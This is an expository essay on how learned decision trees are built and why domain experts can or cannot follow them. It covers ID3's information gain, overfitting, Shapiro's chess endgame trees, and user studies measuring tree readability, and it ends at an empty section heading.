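# Making learned decision trees comprehensible to domain experts

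## How a decision tree is learned and why an expert has to read it

A decision tree sorts cases into classes through a sequence of tests, with the result of each test determining which comes next. Doctors have long drawn such trees by hand. Since the 1960s, computer programs have also learned them from examples. A program takes the records of past patients, each with its diagnosis, and works out which tests to make and in what order. The resulting trees can classify new cases very accurately. Small trees are easy to follow, but the specialists who are supposed to use them often cannot understand large ones.

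The problem is comprehensibility, meaning how well a given reader can follow a model, apply it by hand and explain its decisions. The reader who matters most here is the domain expert, who knows the tree's subject but may not know any machine learning.

Domain experts became involved in decision-tree learning through expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist's judgement and explain their decisions on demand. Builders of these systems at first interviewed specialists and wrote down rules, which was slow. Shapiro's Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), described one working rule per person per day as adequate progress. Specialists often cannot say how they do their work, but they are much better at supplying examples, as they do for apprentices. A program that generalises from examples can make most of the interviewing unnecessary.

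### The parts of a tree

Shapiro introduced the idea with the decision whether to use an umbrella:

```
weather?
  blustery: don't use
  dry:      don't use
  wet:      sheltered?
              yes: don't use
              no:  already soaked?
                     yes: don't use
                     no:  use
```

A case is one thing to classify, here a person's situation at a given moment. Weather, sheltered and soaked are attributes, the properties of a case that the tree can test. "Use" and "don't use" are the classes. Every point in the tree is a node. Three are tests, and the other five are leaves, the end points where the tree assigns a class. A path is the sequence of tests from the top to one leaf. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path, so this tree has a depth of three.

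The attributes allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations, few enough for anyone to check in their head, and only one of them (wet, unsheltered, not yet soaked) leads to "use".

### Growing a tree from the top down

The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote the program ID3 after Donald Michie, a professor of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, set a chess problem to a class at Stanford in 1978. Quinlan described its successor, C4.5, in a 1993 book. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published the CART (Classification and Regression Trees) method in 1984.

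All three grow a tree from the top down. C4.5 took this approach from the psychologist Earl Hunt and his co-workers, as Quinlan (1996) acknowledged. Murthy (1998) described the common procedure in the survey *Automatic Construction of Decision Trees from Data*. It starts with a training set, which consists of cases whose classes are already known.

1. If all the cases at the current node belong to one class, make the node a leaf with that class.
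2. Otherwise, score every possible test by how well it separates the classes.
3. Put the best-scoring test at the node.
4. Make one branch for each outcome of the test and send each case down its branch.
5. Repeat from the first step at the end of every branch where the classes are still mixed.

The score is where the mathematics comes in. ID3 uses entropy, a measure in bits of how mixed a group of cases is. For a group with p cases of one class and n of the other, the entropy is

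I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

It is 0 when every case belongs to the same class and 1 when the two classes are equally common. (With more classes, the formula has one such term for each.) Suppose that a test on attribute A divides the group into smaller groups, and that the i-th of these holds pᵢ cases of the first class and nᵢ of the second. The information gain of the test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, with each smaller group weighted by its share of the cases:

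gain(A) = I(p, n) − Σ ((pᵢ+nᵢ)/(p+n)) · I(pᵢ, nᵢ)

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, worked through an example with 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some unnamed activity and 5 unsuitable. The attributes are outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Before any test the entropy is I(9, 5) = 0.940 bits. Splitting on outlook gives three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Entropy (bits) |
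|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The weighted average is (5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694 bits, so the gain is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. The gain is 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. Outlook has the largest gain, so it goes at the top. The overcast group is already pure and becomes a leaf. A test on humidity separates the classes perfectly among the sunny mornings, and a test on wind does the same among the rainy ones. The finished tree has three tests and five leaves, and temperature does not appear in it.

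This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best test at each node and never revisits the choice. A program could in principle generate every tree that classifies the training set correctly and keep the simplest, but the number of such trees is enormous. ID3 usually finds a fairly simple tree quickly, though Quinlan stated that it may miss a better one.

The formula also includes nothing about the reader. For the twelve umbrella situations, each counted once, it gives weather the highest gain, 0.14 bits against 0.09 for each of the other attributes, so the tree sensibly tests weather first. But when the weather is wet, "sheltered" and "soaked" have exactly the same gain. The tree has to put one of them first, and an expert will find no reason why shelter comes before soaking.

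### Why a tree that is always right grows too large

Training accuracy is the share of training cases that a tree classifies correctly. The procedure above can always raise it to 100%, as long as no two cases have identical attributes but different classes. Reaching 100% is a defect when the data contain errors, because the program cannot tell a mistaken record from a rare but real exception and grows branches to fit both. This is called overfitting, which means that the tree matches accidents of the training set that will not recur in new cases.

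One wrong record among the 14 mornings can change both the size of the tree and its first test. Suppose someone enters the overcast, hot, humid, windless morning as unsuitable when it was suitable. The gain for outlook falls from 0.246 bits to 0.060, and the gain for humidity rises to 0.258, so humidity becomes the first test a reader sees. A tree grown until it fits all 14 records now needs six tests instead of three.

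Much the same happens with real data. In a paper for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986), Quinlan printed a tree for diagnosing an underactive thyroid, grown from 2,514 cases at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. The test at the top compares a hormone measurement with a threshold, and so do three of the eleven tests below it. But on one path, where only three patients remain, all with a history of thyroid surgery, the next test is the source of the referral. The one patient from a source coded "SVI" gets a diagnosis of primary hypothyroidism, and the two from elsewhere get a negative result. The procedure required only that the test fit these three records, but an endocrinologist is unlikely to accept the source of a referral as a medical reason for a diagnosis.

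An artificial problem that Quinlan also built suggests that such material can make up most of a tree. A short rule over nine yes-or-no attributes determined the more likely class of each case, and a tenth attribute was irrelevant. Chance reversed the class one time in ten, so no method could do better than 10% error on new cases. From 400 training cases, the program grew trees that averaged 190 nodes, far more than the short rule is likely to have needed. Their error on two sets of new cases was 17.0% and 18.4%.

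The usual remedy for an overly large tree is pruning, which replaces a branch with a leaf. Errors in the data can make a tree large, but the chess endgame trees that first alarmed researchers were large even though they were learned from error-free data.

Quinlan gave a general argument for preferring the simpler of two trees that both fit the training set. The simpler tree is more likely to capture structure that is really in the problem, so it should do better on new cases. This argument is about accuracy, and the claim that the simpler tree is also more comprehensible needs separate evidence.

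### What an expert reads a tree for

One reason for an expert to read even an accurate tree is that it may contain a test, such as one on referral source, that fits three patients by accident. Accuracy is measured on whatever cases happened to be available, and such a test barely changes it. An expert who reads the path can see at once that something is wrong. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, described how his laboratory made this kind of checking routine. The program displayed its current rules on a screen, and the expert judged whether they made sense to her and whether she could check them mentally. Shapiro called rules that met both criteria "brain-compatible" and remarked that almost all computer programs of the day failed the second.

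Checking a tree is of little use unless the expert can also correct the mistakes she finds. In Michie's account, she could edit the rules directly, but more often she supplied new examples aimed at the part she disliked and ran the learning program again. Either way, she had to understand the tree to know which part was wrong.

An expert also has to decide whether to rely on the tree in a particular case. Shapiro argued that professionals who cannot follow a system's reasoning will either not use it, even if they know that it outperforms them on average, or use it and overrule it at the wrong moment. His evidence came from the Hoogovens hot strip steel mill, where productivity dropped abruptly in 1975. An 18-month study of how far a newly installed, highly automated control system was to blame found that the operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the programs. This reinforced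 their habit of "standing well back" until things were plainly going wrong, so they intervened too late. Productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls. Among other things, the study recommended displays that would help operators predict the automation's performance and understand its decisions, whereas existing displays might show only the state of the process.

The case is limited evidence about decision trees. Shapiro got the account third-hand, the control programs were not decision trees, and poor understanding reinforced the operators' attitude but was not its only cause. Still, the case shows how a system and its users can together do worse than older methods did, which a test of the system's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

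Experts may also want to learn or teach from a model. Michie's example was a University of Illinois program that learned to diagnose soybean disease from 307 plants with known diagnoses, covering 19 diseases. It learned a set of rules rather than a tree, and misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. The rules that the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had worked out in interviews were right 83% of the time, and he raised that to 93% with hard work. He then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material, which he could do only because they were in a form that a plant pathologist could use.

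### Quinlan's complaint

Quinlan, who had done as much as anyone to make tree learning practical, wrote in *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1986), a memo of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that learned trees were accurate and efficient but many were too complex for experts to understand. He found it "questionable" whether such opaque structures could count as knowledge, "no matter how well they function". In the workshop paper, an earlier version of the memo, he explained that knowledge in the ordinary sense is something people can take in and use. A large program in assembly language, the low-level code that processors run, is not knowledge in that sense however well it works, and neither is an incomprehensible tree.

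A tree that gives the right answers may not need to meet this definition in every application. Michie conceded that some applications can tolerate a black box, but not ones like control software for nuclear power stations. Gaines cautions in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures* that a system's excellent performance does not guarantee that there is any comprehensible structure behind it for people to discover. If Gaines is right, some trees may be impossible to make comprehensible without loss.

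Quinlan repeated the complaint in a 1991 foreword, and Breslow and Aha, in *Comparing Tree-Simplification Procedures*, still gave size and complexity as the reasons users had difficulty understanding learned trees.

Quinlan softened his claim about complexity. The workshop paper of November 1986 described the trees as excessively complex and "therefore incomprehensible to experts", while the December memo said that complexity "can render them incomprehensible". The second wording is safer because it leaves open how closely size and comprehensibility are related, which Quinlan's experiments could not have settled. They measured the size of each simplified tree or set of rules and its errors on new cases. He wrote that one shortened thyroid tree would qualify as knowledge "under the most stringent criterion", but this was his own judgment, and he reported no trial in which a doctor tried to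 use the tree.

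## The chess endgame trees that experts could not follow

A doctor may be unable to make sense of a learned tree because the records contain errors, because the tree reflects chance patterns in a small sample, or because it expresses sound medicine in an unfamiliar form. Chess endgames allowed researchers to rule out the first two causes, since a computer can work out the right answer for every position in a small endgame and a learning program can train on all of them. If a chess master still could not follow the tree, the difficulty came from its form.

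### Why endgames suited the question

An endgame is the last phase of a chess game, when few pieces remain. Shapiro borrowed Michie's reasons for using chess: its rules define it completely, it challenges the best human minds, players have written down a great deal of what they know, and a rating scale measures their skill. The full game was far too hard for the learning programs of the time, but researchers could make it easier by removing pieces. People had already written programs by hand for three-piece endgames, though some were slightly wrong. Shapiro reported that four-piece endgames seemed too complex for conventional programming unless the program simply listed every position.

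Such a list is also what supplies the correct answers. A program builds it by working backwards:

1. Mark every position in which White's win is already settled.
2. Where White is to move, mark the position as won if at least one move leads to a marked position.
3. Where Black is to move, mark it as won only if every legal move leads to a marked position.
4. Repeat until no new marks appear. Whatever is still unmarked is not won for White.

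For king and pawn against king, the longest win found in this way takes 19 moves.

Overfitting is not a concern for a tree that fits every entry in the list, because there are no new cases on which it could fail. Shapiro called such a tree a compact replacement for the facts. Strong players were also available to judge the results. Danny Kopec, a US National Master and former Scottish champion, worked with Shapiro on the harder of his two endgames.

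### Quinlan's trees for rook against knight

Quinlan began with king and rook against king and knight, and asked whether a position was lost within a given number of half-moves. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines counts seven versions of the problem, of increasing difficulty. Chess players named the features they thought important, and ID3 built a tree from them. The tree could be completely correct only if no two positions with different results matched on every feature.

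The third version has seven attributes. Four give the distance from each king to the knight and to the rook, with a value of 1, 2 or 3. The other three are yes-or-no attributes that record whether the black king, rook and knight are in line, whether the rook bears on the king, and whether it bears on the knight. These attributes allow 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 combinations. The problem contains 647 cases, of which 34 are lost.

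The tree that ID3 learned has 11 tests and 20 leaves. Here is part of it, with the attribute names written out:

```
black king, rook and knight in line?
  no:  safe
  yes: rook bears on black king?
         no:  safe
         yes: rook bears on knight?
                no:  safe
                yes: distance, black king to knight?
                       1: ...
                       2: ...
                       3: distance, black king to rook?
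                            2: lost
                            3: lost
                            1: distance, rook to white king?
                                 1: lost
                                 2: safe
                                 3: safe
```

The branches for distances 1 and 2, left out here, contain five more tests.

In one example position, the black king is on e8, the white rook on e7, the black knight on e5 and the white king on c7. Black is to move and is in check. The black king, rook and knight are in line on the e-file, and the rook attacks both black pieces, so the answer to each yes-or-no test is yes. The black king is three squares from the knight and one from the rook, and the rook is two squares from the white king. The path down the tree for this position ends at "safe".

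A chess player would reach the same verdict at a glance by seeing that nothing defends the rook, so the black king can take it. If the white king stands on d6 instead, next to the rook, the path ends at "lost". The black king cannot capture a defended rook, so it has to step out of check, and White then takes the knight. The tree has no test for an undefended rook. It tests two distances that amount to the same thing on this path, and the player has to work out why they matter. The player also has to work out that a distance of three between king and knight means the king is too far away to defend the knight in one move.

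The tree had only 11 tests, so a patient player could translate all of it this way. Shapiro wrote that the programs Quinlan obtained from ID3 ran five times as efficiently as the best descriptions people had produced. Robert Reinke and Daniel Fraisl, two University of Illinois students whose project report Shapiro reprinted in his thesis, also praised the programs' speed. But they wrote that the rules ID3 produced were "rarely intelligible to humans", even though a human could execute them.

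### The "total blackout"

The best-known description of the problem is Michie's, which Gaines quotes from Quinlan's 1991 foreword. ID3 had learned a tree for a chess endgame from a complete set of positions. The tree was correct and efficient but "completely incomprehensible to human chess experts". Michie said the experts did not find even a few glimmers of sense in it, "just a total blackout".

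This is thin evidence. Quinlan was retelling a text that Michie had published in 1986, and he names neither the endgame nor the experts. He does not say how many experts there were, how long they spent on the tree or what task they had to perform. The description could fit Quinlan's own rook-against-knight trees or the trees that Shapiro grew at Edinburgh a few years later. Shapiro rated his own trees of this kind "poor" for brain-compatibility, but he did not describe any session alongside the rating in which players tried to read them.

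The claim therefore rests on the word of a few close colleagues. Shapiro was arguing for a different way of building trees, and a research grant held by Michie supported part of Shapiro's work. Quinlan's agreement counts for more because ID3 was his program and he had reason to defend what it produced.

### Shapiro's flat trees

Shapiro first solved two chess endgames by structured induction, using small trees for sub-problems that an expert had named. He then grew flat trees for the same endgames. A flat tree is a single tree learned from all the attributes at once, so he pooled the attributes from all the sub-problems and let ID3 choose among them.

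| | King and pawn against king | King and a7-pawn against king and rook |
|---|---|---|
| Side to move | Black | White |
| Legal positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| Positions won for White | 48,795 | 129,825 |
| Attributes in the pool | 32 | 36 |
| Distinct attribute combinations | 2,412 | 3,196 |
| Combinations ID3 needed for a correct tree | 304 | 175 |
| Flat trees grown | 128 | 50 |

ID3 needed so few combinations because of how it handled large training sets. It built a tree from a random sample, then looked for cases outside the sample that the tree misclassified. It added some of these to the sample and built a new tree, repeating this until no errors remained. The final tree depended on the initial sample and on how many misclassified cases ID3 added each time.

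Shapiro obtained 128 trees for king and pawn against king by varying these settings. All classified every position correctly, but they left out different attributes, and their average time to classify a position ranged from 13.9 to 32.9 milliseconds. An expert who received one of these trees could not tell which tests reflected the endgame and which reflected the random sample.

In the rook endgame, White's pawn is one step from promotion, so White wins unless Black can exploit some delay. Of the 36 attributes, 35 have two values and one has three, which allows about 103 billion combinations, but only 3,196 occur. The 50 flat trees averaged 95.6 nodes, including leaves, or about 47 tests each, since almost every test has two outcomes.

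A tree of this size would fit on two or three printed pages and is half the size of the trees that Quinlan grew from his artificial noisy data, so size alone is a poor explanation of why it should be unreadable. An older program for king and pawn against king, which D. Beal of Queen Mary College in London produced in 1977, also suggests this. It was a table of only 48 rules and was fast and correct, but Shapiro described the rules as "completely opaque to human inspection".

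### The human window

Michie's explanation was that a solution has to fall within what he called the human window, the range of representations that people can both understand and carry out in their heads. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* illustrates the idea with the endgame of king and queen against king and rook.

A computer can play this endgame perfectly by looking up each position in a table of about four million entries. A person could use the table too, but could never memorise it, and its entries give moves without reasons. A computer can also play perfectly by storing only the rules of chess and searching through moves and replies until the game ends. Such a program is easy to understand and check, but nobody could do the search mentally, because human short-term memory fails after a few layers of replies. Even in Shapiro's simpler endgame, checking whether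 a pawn can promote without its king moving takes a search nine half-moves deep, which may involve 30,000 positions if done naively.

Some programs fall between the table and the search, storing some things and calculating others. Such a program might use features a player recognises to group all the positions that require the same move. Or it might divide the endgame into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. A player can understand and apply rules like these. Michie thought researchers should find out whether a human window exists for any given task and, if so, build the program to fit inside it.

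A 1977 conference in Toronto showed what happens outside the window. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the full table for queen against rook. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the queen's side against it. That side can theoretically win from all but a few starting positions, and masters can ordinarily win with it against any human opponent. Berliner and Day tried many times and failed. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but neither Thompson nor his program could supply them. Michie's account gives the names, place and endgame that are missing from the blackout story, but it concerns a table rather than a tree, so it shows only that masters can fail to understand perfect play.

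Reinke and Fraisl judged that people could execute rules like those in a flat tree but rarely understand them. That puts the tree outside the window, on the same side as the table, even though it has only about 96 nodes against the table's 209,718 entries. The reason may be that a program in the window has to group positions by criteria that mean something to a player, as van Emden and Vellino require, whereas ID3 groups positions by information gain.

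Working through a flat tree mentally may not be easy either. One attribute in the rook endgame is whether the black rook safely attacks a square from which it could give checkmate. Shapiro needed 41 statements of code to compute it. Counting nodes gives this test the same weight as checking whether the white king is on a8.

### What made the trees hard to read

Experts could not follow the trees partly because the test with the highest information gain may not be the one a player would consider next. ID3 also chose its training examples statistically. Shapiro found that a flat run left more examples than his structured work did, and that far fewer of them meant anything to an expert. He blamed the incomprehensible trees on these arbitrary examples.

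Shapiro predicted that a flat tree grown from an expert's own examples would be easier to read, but he did not test this. Two other Illinois students, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, grew a flat tree for the rook endgame from examples they had picked by hand. This tree had a different defect, in that some paths ended in empty nodes because no example had the attribute values needed to reach them. A reader who followed such a path would find no answer.

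Flat trees also lack intermediate concepts. In the rook endgame, Black often escapes defeat with a skewer: White promotes the pawn, the rook gives check, the white king has to step aside, and the rook captures the new queen behind it. A player looks for the skewer and then asks whether the white king can guard the square from which the rook will give check. The pool of 36 attributes includes the question about the square but not "Black has a good skewer", because Shapiro's experts had treated that as a sub-problem with its own tree. ID3 can therefore test the square before any other test has established that a skewer is possible, and a reader who finds the question there cannot tell what it is for.

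Repetition makes the trees even harder to follow. Two paths in a tree cannot share a branch, so ID3 must repeat the branch wherever it is needed. The small rook-against-knight tree, for example, tests the distance between the black king and the rook in three places.

Finally, the tests themselves may be obscure. While working on king and pawn against king, Shapiro and his expert, Tim Niblett, often found positions with identical attribute values but different results. They dealt with these clashes by redefining an attribute, sometimes to correct a single error. Removing one clash could create others elsewhere, and special cases in two sub-problems took up at least half of the six weeks' work. Shapiro admitted that the resulting attributes were "cumbersome and internally opaque". Rearranging the tree does not help, because the reader still has to understand each test.

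The attributes for the rook endgame were better. Shapiro explained that he had no database for that endgame at first, so he had to define each attribute as the experts specified, since they would later have to say what was wrong with it. In the pawn endgame, the complete database had exposed every error and encouraged quick patches. The database made chess a clean test of comprehensibility, but it also contributed to the poor attributes. Even so, one rook endgame attribute, described as "a very simple pattern", covers a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check, which have little in common for a player.

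Shapiro did not measure how much each cause contributed. His flat trees used statistically chosen tests and examples and also lacked intermediate concepts, so a poor rating for the whole tree cannot show which mattered most.

### Whether an unreadable tree is knowledge

Michie shared Quinlan's view that knowledge has to be something people can take in. He wrote that a system may be a valuable product if it decides well but cannot explain itself in terms the expert can relate to, but that it belongs with fields like operations research and automatic control and is not an expert system.

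The lookup table is the best support for this view. Van Emden and Vellino compare it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions. They reject Searle's argument as an objection to machines that converse, because a table of replies to every possible conversation could never physically exist. But a table for a chess endgame does exist, and they accept that a program that only looks up its moves is not thinking. If correct answers were enough for knowledge, anyone who copied moves from Thompson's table would know how to play queen against rook. A flat tree is no better than the table for players who cannot interpret it, because it gives them only the answer.

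Unlike a table, however, a flat tree reproduces 209,718 verdicts with fewer than a hundred nodes. This would be impossible if the verdicts followed no pattern, so the tree or its attributes must capture some real structure of the endgame. Much of the compression comes from the attributes, though, which people designed.

A stronger argument for counting the tree as knowledge is that experts have trouble putting their own skill into words. The chess masters Shapiro consulted thought that nobody could ever write down a complete solution to the rook endgame, and none of the chess books he checked mentioned it with the pawn on a7. Yet a master who plays the endgame well surely knows something about it. If skill counts as knowledge even when the expert cannot explain it, it seems arbitrary to exclude a tree because nobody can read it.

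A master can still pass the skill on through examples, which is how Shapiro obtained the small trees for his sub-problems, but the examples that ID3 selected for its flat trees meant little to experts. People can therefore learn from the master in a way that they cannot learn from the tree, and Michie's definition depends on this difference. Someone who wants only correct verdicts can reasonably ignore it, particularly in chess, where a database can confirm every verdict without anyone reading the tree.

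The database for the rook endgame wrongly listed one position as a win for White, with the white king on a3, the pawn on a7, the black king on a1 and the black rook on b8. White can capture the rook and promote, but a new queen or rook would leave Black with no legal move, which is a draw, and a bishop or knight is too weak to win. Shapiro discovered the mistake by checking the database against rules he had built with chess experts. A flat tree learned from the database alone would have been marked correct for repeating the mistake.

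## Measuring how readable a tree is

Shapiro rated his flat trees "poor" for brain-compatibility, but this was a personal judgement that nobody else could repeat. Comparing two trees, or programming a computer to choose between them, requires a numerical measure. Researchers can give people a tree and record how well they use it, or count something in the tree, such as its leaves, and assume that the count reflects comprehensibility. Counting takes far less effort, and a program can do it thousands of times while it searches for a tree. But the count is useful only if it predicts how well people will use the tree, which depends on what they want to do with it.

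### What a reader does with a tree

Suppose an engineer has two trees for deciding whether a pump can keep running, and both classify the same 100 pumps correctly. The number in brackets at each leaf is how many pumps reach it.

```
Tree A
vibration below 3 mm/s?
  yes: run                                (70)
  no:  vibration above 7 mm/s?
         yes: stop                        (15)
         no:  temperature below 60 °C?
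                yes: run                  (10)
                no:  vibration below 5 mm/s?
                       yes: run           (3)
                       no:  stop          (2)

Tree B
bearing older than 5 years?
  no:  oil clean?
         yes: run                         (50)
         no:  stop                        (7)
  yes: temperature below 60 °C?
         yes: run                         (33)
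         no:  stop                        (10)
```

The engineer might use a tree in at least five ways:

- **Classify a case by hand.** A pump vibrating at 6 mm/s at 70 °C passes four tests in tree A and ends at "stop".
- **Explain a decision.** The pump has to stop because it is hot and vibrates at between 5 and 7 mm/s. The engineer has to merge three separate vibration tests to say this.
- **Say what would change it.** Cooling the pump below 60 °C would be enough, and so would reducing the vibration below 5 mm/s. To find this out, she has to look at branches that the pump did not take.
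- **Check a general claim.** Someone says that tree A never stops a pump cooler than 60 °C. She has to look at every "stop" leaf, and finds that the claim is false for pumps vibrating above 7 mm/s.
- **Spot a mistake.** Tree B lets a pump with a new bearing and clean oil run however hot it gets. No such pump among the 100 needed to stop, but an engineer would probably object.

Classifying by hand is the easiest of these to test, and it requires the least understanding. *ReShap* (2026) contains a tree that imitates a program playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In one example, the reader checks that attribute F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. The reader can do this without knowing what F13 is. Reinke and Fraisl had made the same complaint about ID3's chess rules. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also tested people by having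 them predict a model's output, but it treats prediction as only one component of understanding.

*User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Dumas and Frénay, 2019) lists three things to record for any of these tasks: people's errors, the time they take and their opinions.

### Counting leaves, tests and attributes

The number of leaves measures the size of the whole tree. Each leaf corresponds to one if-then rule (*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, 2025), so to know everything the tree does, a reader has to take in as many rules as there are leaves.

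Depth reflects only the longest path, and few cases may follow it. The average path length, which Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, use as an indicator of comprehensibility, is the mean number of tests that a case passes before it reaches a leaf. If n_l of the n cases reach leaf l, and the leaf lies d_l tests below the top, then

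average path length = Σ (n_l / n) · d_l

In tree A, a pump goes through (70 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 100 = 1.5 tests on average. Every pump in tree B goes through two tests.

Another measure is the number of different attributes tested, either in the whole tree or along one path. Acharya (2024) calls the count for a path its explanation size. A long path may still give a compact explanation if it tests the same attribute several times, as with the pump that vibrates at between 5 and 7 mm/s.

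| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5 | 4 |
| Depth | 4 | 2 |
| Average path length, weighted by cases | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Different attributes in the tree | 2 | 3 |
| Different attributes on a path, averaged over cases | 1.15 | 2.0 |

Tree B is simpler by leaves and depth, and tree A is simpler by the other three measures. The comparison of average path length also depends on which cases are averaged. If the engineer consults the tree only about pumps that have to stop, the average is 38/17 = 2.24 tests for tree A and still 2 for tree B, so tree B is simpler by this measure.

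None of these counts reflects how hard a single test is, which was already a problem with Shapiro's chess attributes. Recent methods for learning trees can make this problem worse. *Literati* (2026) treats the depth of paths and the number of leaves as the main influences on comprehensibility, and its program reduces the number of leaves by allowing more complicated tests. On a data set about rice, a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary 40-leaf tree. But one cannot tell from the number of leaves whether people find the 20-leaf tree easier to understand.

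### How leaves and depth affected readers

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) report the most detailed experiment on the shape of trees. They recruited 69 people from a research institute in Slovenia and a university department in Croatia, and 52 completed all 98 survey questions: 26 computing students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal and reptile, so that everyone knew the subject. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7, and each test had two to four outcomes.

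Four of the survey's tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | Questions | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say what would have to change for a different class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer the question, had the strongest influence on time and perceived difficulty. The researchers compared pairs of question depths while holding the number of leaves and outcomes per test constant. In the classification task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated it significantly harder in 16. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial, because a reader who finds the answer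 near the top of the tree can ignore the rest.

Tree size mattered more when people had to check a statement or find an unusual property, because those tasks required reading more of the tree. The effect of depth is harder to interpret for the question of what would have to change. Answering it took one mouse click per level of depth, so some of the extra time was spent clicking.

Errors are weaker evidence than response times. Errors increased with question depth in every task except classification, but the increases were not statistically significant. The classification questions were so easy that the researchers attributed the few wrong answers to slips.

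After these tasks, the participants rated 11 whole trees for comprehensibility. The average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes, 0.57 with depth and 0.17 with the number of outcomes per test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose exactly in line with the count. When people compared two nine-leaf trees, of depths 2 and 4, their average preference was close to zero.

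Question depth and the number of leaves can each be the best predictor, because question depth predicts how long people take to answer one question and the number of leaves predicts what they think of the whole tree.

Piltaver and colleagues also proposed two new measures. One adds up the depths of all the leaves, and had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. The other adds up the number of outcomes of each test along every path from the root to a leaf, and had a correlation of 0.90. In a tree where every test has two outcomes, the second sum is exactly twice the first, so the difference between the two correlations must come from trees with wider branching. When the researchers weighted each leaf by its share of the cases, the second measure's correlation rose to 0.94. Weighting the first measure the same way turns it into the average path length.

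The correlation comes from only 11 small trees about one familiar subject, so it may not generalize far. The largest tree in the survey had 20 nodes, far fewer than Shapiro's flat trees for the rook endgame. Piltaver and colleagues advised caution in applying their results to large trees.

The drawing of the tree mattered too. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant no difference:

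| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | Plain indented text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for attributes and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

An analyst can improve the names and the drawing without changing any of the tree's decisions. Participants' preference for the diagram may be exaggerated because they had used that style throughout the survey. They also took longer and made more errors when checking negated statements than positive ones, and this difference in wording had a larger effect than question depth, leaves or branching.

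### Trees compared with tables, rules and text

Two experiments from 2011 reached different conclusions about whether a tree is the best format. In one, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare models in pairs and say which was easier to understand. The models came from three learning programs that produced trees and three that produced rules. The students found trees more comprehensible, and in some cases they preferred smaller trees to larger ones. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, suspect that some of the simple trees were rated badly because they contradicted what the students already knew. If so, the ratings partly measured whether the students believed the tree.

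Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, measured performance as well as opinion. Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions so that each case matches exactly one entry. In every format, larger models led to more errors, slower answers and lower confidence. Logical questions, such as whether a statement agreed with the model, were much harder than classification. In the Slovenian and Croatian survey, by contrast, checking a statement was about as easy as classifying an animal, perhaps because the participants worked in computing.

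Trees did better than tables in other experiments. In *Structured tools and conditional logic*, an experiment on programming tasks, people were best at identifying the conditions that call for each action when they used trees, next best with structured English and worst with tables. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* compared four formats in DEX, an expert system for decision support, and trees were rated clearly best on comprehensibility, clarity and difficulty.

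A drawing is not always easier to understand than text. *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (1997) repeated an earlier experiment and again found text more comprehensible than certain graphical notations. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested how well 231 crowd workers could predict a computer agent's decisions. Trees generally helped more than text, but people with little computing experience did better with text.

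Size is a poor guide to readability when comparing models in different formats. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), participants who knew how to program answered questions about diabetes risk using either a tree of 31 nodes or a much shorter list of rules. They were at least as accurate with the tree. One explanation is that readers of a tree can skip the branches that don't apply, while readers of a rule list have to check that no earlier rule applies before using a later one.

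No single format ranked first in all of these results. The ranking changed with the readers' training and the task, so a count of leaves or rules is safest for comparing models in the same format.

### Where performance and preference disagree

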